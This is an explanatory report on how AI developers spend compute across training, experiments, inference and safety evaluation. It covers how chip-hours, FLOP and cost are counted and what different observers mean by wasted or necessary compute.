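# Identifying wasteful and necessary compute in AI training and evaluation

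## What AI compute is spent on and what it means to waste it

Compute is the work that specialised chips do when they train, test or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is one of three technical inputs to a model, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that sit in large data centres and use a lot of power. For that reason, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats compute as an input that outsiders can detect and count.

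Every AI developer has a limited amount of compute. The same chip can train a new model, run an experiment, answer a paying customer or test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and time spent on one of these can't be used for the others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the uses into three categories: serving customers, capability research, which makes models more able, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm and includes testing them. Deciding which compute was wasted is harder than categorizing it, partly because people mean quite different things by "wasted".

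### One model from first experiment to customer

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of language models, in late 2025 and published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time and electricity used. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

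The team began by training small models, many with a billion parameters or fewer, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every question about data or design. They compared the results and used the better choices in larger models. In these experiments, the chips do the same kind of computation as in full training, but for less time.

Compute also goes to synthetic data, which is text that one model generates for another to train on. At this stage the chips run existing models. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate fine-tuning data and to remove practice problems that the model already solved too often to learn from.

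Pre-training is the longest stage. The model predicts each token in a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The chips compute how far off the predictions were and slightly adjust every parameter to improve them. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens this way, which took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes and restarts. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents.

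A pre-trained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant until it is fine-tuned. In fine-tuning, the model first imitates worked answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, some chips generate attempts at problems with checkable answers while others update the model towards the attempts that succeeded. For Olmo's reasoning models, the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips updating the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch.

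Teams evaluate models throughout this process. They use chips to run the model on test questions, then use the scores to choose among candidates. For instance, after 36 hours of training on worked answers, the Olmo team spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming versions. A safety evaluation, which tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves badly or can be misused despite its safeguards, uses chips in much the same way.

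The institute then gave Olmo 3 away, so whoever downloads it supplies the chips to run it. A commercial developer runs its own model for its customers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, whether the output goes to a customer, a researcher or a tester. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across all answers can be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about as much compute to serve customers in 2025 as it did for research and training combined.

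Public discussion of what a model cost usually concerns the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, define the final run as the compute used to train that particular model, including fine-tuning. R&D compute also includes earlier experiments, synthetic data generation and the training of unreleased models, and the final run accounts for less than half of the total.

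### Counting it

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures how much arithmetic a job involved, whatever chip did it. Engineers book machines in chip-hours, and accountants track the cost in money. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, gives all three measures for one model: about 250,000 chip-hours, €500,000 at €2 an hour, and 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

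None of these converts directly into another. Most of the EngGPT2 hours ran on the A100, an older Nvidia chip that does less in an hour than an H100. Morrison and colleagues keep the Frontier hours separate from the rest for the same reason. Each of Frontier's AMD chips contains two processors, which they count separately, so even the number of hours depends on a counting convention. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. An H100-hour is one hour's use of one H100. A hypothetical developer that uses 100 million H100-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night and, at $2 per H100-hour, would pay $200 million.

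The price of compute also changes. The cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The same experiment therefore became much more expensive, even though it required the same amount of computation.

The number of chip-hours needed for a given amount of arithmetic depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves (engineers call this "model FLOP utilisation", or MFU). Olmo's larger model reached about 41% in pre-training. For a newer model on newer chips, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% when the run was going steadily and 18% on average, which was lower because of slow warm-up after restarts. Monitoring software often displays a different figure, "GPU utilisation", the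 share of time a chip is executing anything. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) warns against reading that figure as efficiency, since it can count a chip as busy while the chip waits for memory or for other chips.

Low utilisation isn't proof of waste either. EngGPT2's utilisation stayed well below 10% during fine-tuning. Its developers expected this, because generating text token by token, in small batches and with frequent pauses for the chips to synchronise, leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Showing waste would require identifying a better way to do the same job.

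### Four things that people call waste

Whether compute is wasted depends on the purpose it is judged against. An hour of compute spent answering customers brings in revenue for the sales department, but the researcher next in the queue loses an experiment. Much of the confusion about wasted compute comes from treating four complaints as one, though each needs different evidence.

The most obvious complaint is that chips sit idle or repeat work that failed. SmolLM3, a small model from the AI company Hugging Face, had trained on a trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens when the team noticed that it was doing worse than it should. They had split the model across several chips, each of which needed its own random starting numbers, and a bug had given them all the same ones. The fix required restarting the whole run, according to jianyuh's *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025). Hardly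 anyone, whatever their aims, would want to do that work twice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) adds that published reports show only what worked, so outsiders seldom hear of such losses. Idle time is less clearly wasteful. In Olmo's training, the chips that update the model waited three-quarters of the time even after considerable engineering. Assigning more chips to write attempts would not have fully fixed this, because a few very long attempts delay the rest. Until somebody finds a better method, getting the result requires that idle time.

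Chips that work flawlessly can still waste compute if they are used to find an answer that already exists. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how design choices affect a model's handling of long texts, trained 26 models using roughly 170,000 H100-hours. The researchers released all of them, partly so that others could reuse them and the compute would serve more research. A second laboratory that trained the same 26 models would learn little unless it had reason to doubt the results and wanted to check them. Companies keep many findings secret, and a rival that repeats a secret experiment wastes compute from society's point of view, but it may have had no other way to learn the result.

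A third complaint is about work that yields something new, but not enough of it. After the first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips (about 113,000 chip-hours) and got a better model. Whether the improvement justified the compute depends on how much it was worth and what else those chips could have done. We can measure the compute used and the gain in test scores, but careful people may disagree about how much that gain is worth.

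The remaining complaint is about productive work that someone wants slowed for safety. A person who expects more capable AI to bring a serious risk of catastrophe may consider an efficient capability project the worst possible use of chips. Gan models several proposals of this kind, including a temporary halt to capability research. A developer may believe it needs the same project to survive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI company Anthropic maintains in its filing to sell shares to the public that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it would accept most measures to slow down only if the whole industry did. Records of chip use don't help determine who is right. It would help most to know how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Even then, people would have to decide how much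 danger to accept for how much benefit. This is a dispute about goals, so an auditor who classifies such work as waste is taking a side.

The complaints can even conflict. If a developer that is short of chips finds a way to keep them all busy, it will probably use the recovered hours for more research, which would not help someone who wants capability research slowed.

### Failed experiments

A training run can be necessary even if its result is not used in the final model. When the Olmo team trained their larger model on worked answers, they tried four learning rates (the rate sets how large a step the model takes at each update), using 256 chips for 36 hours on each. They merged the results of two runs into the larger model. The other two, which took about 18,000 chip-hours, contributed nothing to it directly, but they ruled out two of the rates. Ettinger and colleagues say there is little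 theory to guide this stage, so the team could find the best rates only by trying them.

The fair way to judge a run is by what the team knew when they launched it. The run was justified if there was a real chance that the result would change what they did next, and if that chance was worth the compute. By this standard, a failed experiment can be justified, and a successful one can be wasteful if the team would have made the same decision whatever the result. Starting the SmolLM3 run may have been perfectly sensible, so the question is whether a check that used little compute would have exposed the bug before the model had trained on a trillion tokens.

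Ratios of useful to discarded work therefore prove little by themselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can detect concepts that researchers have planted in their internal activity, took about 600 chip-hours. Only a fifth of them went on the experiments in the paper, which is normal for exploratory work. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, a larger project, took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run used. If runs are judged by what was known beforehand, almost any failure can be defended afterwards as a reasonable bet. That test works properly only where somebody wrote down, before the run, what it was meant to settle.

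### Who asks, and what counts as necessary

Developers ask what compute is wasted because they are short of chips. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that Andrew Dai left Google after concluding that he could not get enough compute there to work on how models understand images. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that OpenAI shut down its video tool Sora in March 2026 to free computing power. In its IPO filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand exceeds supply. The shortage is uneven, however. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers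 Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggested that some developers had rented too much.

People concerned with energy look at total consumption. Olmo 3, a modest project by commercial standards, consumed about 12.3 gigawatt-hours. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Greater efficiency may not reduce the total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates that the energy used in training grew exponentially over a decade despite better hardware, which suggests that developers used the efficiency gains to do more training.

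Outside evaluators, who test models they did not build, need to know whether a test used enough compute to detect what it was designed to detect. Regulators considering limits on AI development need to know what a limit would prevent. Both questions are about necessary compute, meaning the compute needed to answer a stated safety question correctly.

Running too few attempts in an evaluation can produce a wrong answer that is easy to overlook. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and an evaluator wants to know whether it can do the task at all. If the evaluator runs 20 independent attempts, there is about a two-in-three chance that all of them fail and the evaluator wrongly reports that the model can't do the task. With 200 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls below 2%. The additional 180 attempts are needed for a reliable answer, even though they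 would look like pointless repetition in a log of chip use. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary capability tests, where random noise hid small differences between models. They added questions to some of the noisy tests and dropped others.

The definition needs a stated, specific question, because one as broad as "is the model safe?" would justify any amount of testing. It also takes the model as given. Otherwise the entire training run would count as necessary, since there would be nothing to test without it. If two tests would settle the question equally well, only the one that uses less compute can count as necessary. Compute isn't necessary just because it belongs to a safety project, since a safety team can also leave chips idle or repeat a settled result. Most compute is neither necessary in this sense nor wasted. For example, answering a paying customer's question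 about a spreadsheet settles nothing about safety, but the developer has good reason to use compute for it.

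## Accounting for where the compute goes

We need to know how much compute a developer puts into each kind of work to tell how much it wastes, or whether its safety tests get enough. A compute account is a table that assigns all of a developer's compute in a period to named uses. Companies rarely disclose these accounts, as Denain and Wu note, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates or cover a single project or week.

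### Building the account

Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a method of accounting for compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to publish these accounts regularly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in capability research, but the accounts would also have other uses.

The accountant begins by choosing a period and a unit. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks, which would reveal shifts in compute soon after they happen. A year is better for work that comes in bursts, such as testing before a release. Their unit is the chip-hour, converted to a common chip when the developer uses several kinds. The conversion takes judgement. Nvidia's H800, for instance, has the same peak speed as the H100 but worse memory and slower links between chips. If the accountant converts by peak speed, an hour on either chip counts the same, though the H800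 will get less done in a job that moves a lot of data. Dean and Larsen therefore ask developers to publish their conversion ratios with the account.

A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs how many chips each job held and for how long. Multiplying the two gives chip-hours, so a job that held 8 chips for 10 hours used 80 chip-hours. This total includes any time the chips spent waiting while the job held them, which can be much of it.

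A scheduler log doesn't show what a job was for. Dean and Larsen would label each entry. A research job would carry its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets, along with pointers to whatever launched it and whatever it launched. An inference entry would carry the user's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later went into training. The pointers matter because people no longer start all the jobs. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent's name on a job reveals little about the job's purpose, so the accountant has to follow the pointers back to a project.

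Inference servers are harder to account for. The same machine may handle a customer's question, a researcher's coding agent and an evaluator's test within a few seconds, and the scheduler will record all of it as one long job. The hours then have to be split among users by some other measure, such as the number of tokens each user's requests used.

Every job must then be classified by use, and Dean and Larsen would have AI and people share that work. People can review the large jobs one by one and check a sample of the others, because a few large jobs take most of the compute. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, studied the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. They found that 13% of the runs took 89% of the compute. Nineteen runs took 30% of it, each using more than three chip-years,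 while 42% of the runs used less than a chip-day each and hardly affected the total. Misclassifying one of those nineteen would distort the account more than misclassifying a thousand of the small ones.

Some jobs serve two purposes. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. Other ways of splitting such jobs come up later.

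Finally, the accountant subtracts the compute used by all jobs from the compute that was available, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The difference should be idle time from spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that nobody has switched on yet, but it would also include any job missing from the logs. Maintenance records or electricity readings can show whether the chips were off.

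The number of chips must include those the developer rents from others and exclude those it rents out. Some developers rent most of their compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. OpenAI, for example, owned no significant amount of compute in 2024.

The Moshi study covers a single project, so it can't be reconciled in this way. Kyutai's runs took about 3 million chip-hours over nine months, on a rented cluster of 1,016 H100s that could have supplied about 6.7 million in that time. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that the cloud company gave the remaining machines to other work. That is reasonable for measuring how much compute one model used, but it means that their figures can't include idle machines.

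The invented developer from the previous section uses 100 million H100-hours a year. The table below shows where that compute goes. All the figures are made up.

| Use | Million H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | What belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | $90 million | Answers to users, and the filters that check their requests for misuse |
| Final training | 10 | $20 million | Runs that produce released models, including fine-tuning |
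| Experiments and synthetic data | 35 | $70 million | Trial runs, unreleased models, generated training text |
| Safety research and evaluation | 3 | $6 million | Safety experiments, tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour |
| Idle or failed | 7 | $14 million | Unused machines, and runs whose results nobody could use |
| Total | 100 | $200 million | |

Suppose 5 million of the 7 million hours in the last row were idle and 2 million went to failed runs. The scheduler would then show 95 million hours of jobs, and the company would have to explain the other 5 million from its maintenance records. A run counts as failed only if it performed so badly that it couldn't even help in choosing settings, which is close to the definition López-Rauhut and colleagues use. An experiment that ruled out a bad idea goes under experiments.

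### Converting FLOP into hours and money

Outsiders seldom see scheduler logs. For a released model they can often estimate the FLOP of its training, and they need a way to turn that into chip-hours and money. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of FLOP one chip performs in an hour. It equals the chip's theoretical speed, times the fraction of that speed the job achieves, times the number of seconds in an hour. Dividing the job's total FLOP by this number gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the hourly price per chip gives the cost.

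An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 30% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 9.4 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 15% utilisation, the run needs 18.7 million chip-hours and costs about $37 million, although it does the same amount of arithmetic and probably produces the same model.

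In practice, cost estimates have to allow for uncertainty about utilisation and price. For pre-training and for fine-tuning on worked answers, Denain and Wu assume that utilisation is between 15% and 35% and that the price is between $1.50 and $3 an hour. The run above would cost about $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and about $56 million at 15% and $3. A cost estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more even when the FLOP count is exact.

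Reinforcement learning widens the range further, because its utilisation is even lower. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 5%, a given amount of arithmetic takes six times as many chip-hours as at 30%, and at 1% it takes thirty times as many. Developers now put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, so this assumption can determine how expensive a model appears.

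The formula can also convert chip-hours into FLOP. If the invented developer's final training ran at 30% utilisation, its 10 million H100-hours performed about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its experiments ran at half that utilisation, because short jobs involve more waiting and restarting, their 35 million hours would come to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Final training would then make up 22% of the two rows combined in hours, but 36% in FLOP. Both figures are correct. A finance department cares about hours because it pays for them whether or not the chips do much, while a regulator who wants to know how much computation went into a model cares about FLOP.

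### How much goes to final training

Denain and Wu applied the formula to three companies and estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million respectively when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

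For the Chinese companies, the total therefore comes from financial documents, and only the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Developers spend money on a model months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released in a period starting one quarter later. They then ran the formula 50,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs but using the same utilisation and price for every model in each round. This is sensible because if their guess about utilisation is too high, it is probably too high for all the models, and the errors won't cancel out.

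MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving the whole Hailuo family out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's share may be somewhat too high because the R&D spending it disclosed covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not the cost of its own machines.

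The OpenAI estimate rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI, the research group that published both analyses, estimated the total from press reports. According to these, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, one instalment of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would rise to $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall to 8%. The reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

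The amount of compute used in the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it based its estimate on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives 86 million and 396 million H100-hours. Even the lower figure is most of what the invented developer uses in a year.

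None of these doubts changes the main finding. OpenAI's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of five, and MiniMax's by a factor of more than two, for final runs to make up half of either company's R&D compute spending. But the three percentages are too rough to rank the companies. Denain and Wu considered whether a company that trails the leaders can skip experiments by copying what already works, and so spend a larger share of its R&D compute budget on final runs. MiniMax's estimate fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't.

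The Moshi study is more precise because Kyutai gave the researchers its logs. They sorted the same chip-hours in two ways, first by what the chips were doing within each run. Training itself took 90% of the compute, validation, which checks the model's progress on held-out data, took 2.8%, and evaluation on test data took 7.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute was used to generate speech samples for people to listen to. These figures exclude the text model that Moshi was built on, for which the researchers had only totals.

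The researchers also sorted the compute by the purpose of each run. Design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and training the final models less than 4%. The remaining 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters. The two breakdowns overlap, so their figures can't be added together. For example, the training, validation and evaluation in a failed run all count as "failed" in the breakdown by purpose.

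Neither breakdown shows how much compute Kyutai used for safety work. The 7.2% covers tests of how well the model was learning, not safety evaluation, and the safety analyses are mixed in with the ablations. López-Rauhut and colleagues ask whether so much evaluation during training was worthwhile on top of validation, but their question is about measuring progress.

Final training accounts for a low share of Moshi's compute, even compared with other research projects. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite 31% for BLOOM, an open language model, and 18% for the latest generation of Olmo. They attribute part of the difference to novelty. The text model underneath Moshi was a fairly standard design, and its final run took 15.5% of the compute Kyutai used to develop it. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, the final pre-training run took 3.9% of the compute used for that stage. The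 BLOOM figure also covers only work done on the cluster that trained the final model, so it would overstate the final run's share if other experiments were run elsewhere.

This makes it hard to set a normal ratio of experiments to final training. A developer trying something new may need forty hours of other work for each hour of final training, while one repeating a known recipe may need five or six.

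### How much goes to safety

Few companies have said how much of their compute goes to safety. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development. For research led by AI, the figure was 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements that would help the public follow AI development: how compute is divided, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people can oversee AI agents. The company also plans to give independent evaluators enough access to monitor these measurements.

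The 6% comes from a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A single week can be unrepresentative. The invented developer spends 3 million of its 48 million hours of R&D on safety, or just over 6%. Suppose it does half of that safety work in the four weeks before its one release of the year. Safety would then take about 41% of R&D compute in those weeks and a little over 3% in the others, so a one-week sample would almost certainly be far from the annual figure. Anthropic releases models more often and probably tests more steadily, so its weeks may differ less, but one week of data isn't enough to tell.

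Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. Soni reports that the company counted as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally. If there was a lot of such work, 6% could be well below the share of compute that helped safety in some way. Anthropic could settle this by publishing a separate figure for the compute used on that work.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The invented developer could truthfully say that it devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, or 3% of all its compute, or nearly a third as much as it uses for final training. Two companies' percentages are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

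Even a perfectly accurate figure for safety's share of compute would measure only part of a safety effort. Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A team that spends a month reading a model's transcripts may use very little compute. A low share is therefore weak evidence that a company neglects safety, and a high share may only mean that its safety team chose compute-intensive experiments.

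### Deciding what counts

Two people can work from the same logs and get different totals for the compute used to develop a model, depending on whether they count discarded runs, synthetic data generation, other models used in training, and evaluation.

In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a rule for counting the compute that went into a single model, as the basis for a legal limit on training compute. An earlier computation counts if changing its result could have changed what the model produces. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another model wrote some of the data, that model's training counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. If a developer trains several versions and people discard all but one, the discarded versions don't count.

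In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof wants to limit how fast a company can do research, and so counts the FLOP of all the company's R&D, including failed runs. For synthetic data, a borderline case, felipecalerof suggests asking whether the company controls or buys the compute and gets some research benefit from it.

Suppose that 5 million of the invented developer's 35 million hours of experiments and synthetic data produced text that trained the released models. Aguirre's rule would give a total of 15 million hours, made up of 10 million for final training and 5 million for the data. The company-wide rule would give about 50 million, because it also counts the other experiments, the safety research and the 2 million hours of failed runs. (Both rules are meant for FLOP, but the invented account has only hours.) Both totals are correct,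 but they suit different purposes. Failed runs matter little for a limit on how powerful a single model may become. A limit on the pace of research has to count the experiments, because they are most of what it is meant to restrict.

As a rough check on a company's R&D figure, felipecalerof suggests subtracting its inference from all the compute it owns. For the invented developer, subtracting the 45 million hours spent serving customers leaves 55 million, which is 5 million too high because it still includes idle time. "Inference" must also mean only serving customers, because subtracting the inference that generates synthetic data or runs tests would remove research from the total.

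Aguirre's treatment of discarded runs depends on whether a person or a program chose which runs to keep. The two learning-rate runs that the Olmo team dropped affected the final model, since they showed which rates to use. They would stay out of the count because people made the choice. If a program had made it automatically, Aguirre's exception wouldn't cover them. This difference is becoming important. Anthropic says that Claude now leads 26% of its AI research and development, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. As AI systems take over the choice of which runs to keep, a model's counted compute could rise sharply even if the developer runs exactly the same experiments.

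Distillation, which is training one model on the output of another, raises a different problem. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Under Aguirre's rule, the compute for a MiniMax model trained on those exchanges would include what Anthropic used to train Claude, which MiniMax can't know. MiniMax's own account would show the exchanges only as a payment for access, while Anthropic's would show them as ordinary use of compute for serving customers. Dean and Larsen address a related problem within one company by putting customer conversations that the developer later uses for training in a separate box, so that readers can see how much of the "serving" also feeds research.

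Totals for single models can't simply be added up, either. If a developer fine-tunes one base model into three products, each product's total under Aguirre's rule includes the full compute of the base model. That is right for comparing each product with a limit, but adding the three totals would count the base model three times. An account of a company's compute has to count a shared base model once, as Denain and Wu do.

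Evaluation can be included in a count of development compute or left out. A test that runs automatically during training usually sits inside the training job, so the scheduler's total for a final run may include several per cent of evaluation even if nobody decided to include it. A separate safety test before release is easy to leave out. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference and then divide them by whether they do much to improve capabilities. Under felipecalerof's test they would probably count as R&D, since researchers nearly always learn something useful from them. If a company had a fixed allowance of R&D compute, each extra safety test would then use up some of it. If all evaluation were left out, a company could avoid counting its ordinary experiments by calling them evaluations.

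The totals also depend on whether free users count as customers. Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion, or at most 27%, on serving paying customers. It estimates that free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million. Including free users raises the share spent on serving people to about 34%. A year earlier, paying customers alone accounted for up to 44%.

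Estimates for other companies vary just as much. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. Z.ai's accounts for the first half of that year show $183 million and $9 million. Even figures from one research group can be inconsistent about the period they cover. Epoch gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the four quarters that end at the same date. The longer period includes the shorter one, so both figures can't be right unless they count different things.

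Choices like these can change the answer to a policy question. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the main version of the model, capability research is the better source if it uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute. Gan concludes that the compute should come from research, citing one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73% matches Tom's Hardware's figures for Anthropic and includes compute for free users. Without them, at least 66% remains for training, research and internal use. Subtracting 6% of that for safety work leaves about 62%, just under Gan's threshold. The true share may still be above the threshold because the 66% is a minimum, and the 6% comes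 from a different period. To settle the question, the accounts would have to list capability research separately.

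## Finding waste in training and experiments

The hypothetical developer uses 35 million H100-hours for experiments and synthetic data, and another 7 million are idle or lost to failures. This lost time is the easiest waste to prove because machines record it. Proving that repeated work was wasteful takes more judgement. It is harder still to show that a small gain wasn't worth the compute, or that a company shouldn't have trained a model because a rival already had a similar one.

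### Lost time

Singh, in *Explained*, describes "dark GPUs", chips that companies have bought but can't run, usually for lack of electricity. Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth a month after that, and it kept some of them in warehouses until it had power for them. Dark GPUs never appear in a scheduler's log, and a compute account that starts from the machines in service will miss them. They tie up money, but better scheduling would not recover their hours because no job could have run on them.

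Other chips have power but sit idle. A Chinese government research institute put the country's supply of AI computing in 2025 at about 3.8 billion chip-hours and its use at 1.4 billion, or 37%. Huxiu's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports both this figure and a Tencent Cloud manager's estimate that utilisation averages below 30%. The institute counted only hours used, while the manager multiplied a load factor of 0.5, for how fully the chips are occupied, by an efficiency factor of 0.6, for how fast they run. Both figures suggest that many chip-hours go unused, though leading platforms reach 90–95% utilisation. Many small centres, often built with local subsidies and serving few customers, reach 20–30%.

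TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports an even lower figure from Cast AI, which sells software for running cloud clusters more cheaply. The company found that GPU utilisation averaged 5% across tens of thousands of business clusters. This is a poor guide to waste in AI development, because developers do not train large models on most of these clusters, and the best organisation in the same data reached 49% on its H200 chips.

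A chip can also sit idle while a job holds it. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded what 756 chips in a university cluster were doing every second for 31 days. They called a chip "execution-idle" if it had a program loaded but, for at least five seconds, its compute and memory activity stayed below 5% and its data traffic below one gigabyte per second. A chip with no program loaded was in "deep idle". In jobs of two hours or more, chips spent 61% of the time active, 15% execution-idle and 24% in deep idle (for instance, while the job downloaded a model). The five-second rule leaves out shorter pauses, so the real idle share is higher. University jobs are more varied than a developer's main training run, so these figures are a better guide to the developer's experiments than to that run.

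Energy readings can't replace this kind of measurement. Deep idle took 24% of the time in those jobs but only 7% of the energy, because an unloaded chip draws little power. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that failures and restarts consume about 10% of a data centre's power, but their share of chip-hours could be quite different.

Large jobs usually keep chips busier than small ones. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that on a cluster one organisation used to develop language models, jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4%, while small jobs spent most of their time below 20%. The large jobs also took most of the hours, so averaging over jobs will show far more idleness than averaging over hours.

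Counting failed jobs can mislead in the same way. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work in 2023 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on 4,704 chips. The researchers combined scheduler logs with chip readings taken every 15 seconds and error messages from the jobs. About 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20–30% of chip time. The other 70–80% may include useful work, because hardware faults are common in long training runs, and a run that crashes after a week may be recorded as failed even if the team resumes it from a saved copy and keeps nearly all the work.

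### What a crash costs

Training on thousands of chips stops often because one broken part can halt them all. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 in 2024. Of these, 419 were unexpected. The table compares that run with the training of Meta's older OPT model and two newer models, Solar Open and Beam. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses Solar Open's training, and Beam is from the company Reflection. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

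| Run | Chips | Time | Interruptions | Hours between them | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | 2 weeks | over 40 | under 8.4 | under 8,400 |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | 3.1 | up to 51,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 1,294 hours | 23 | 56 | 27,000 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 20.2 days | 103 | 4.7 | 29,000 |

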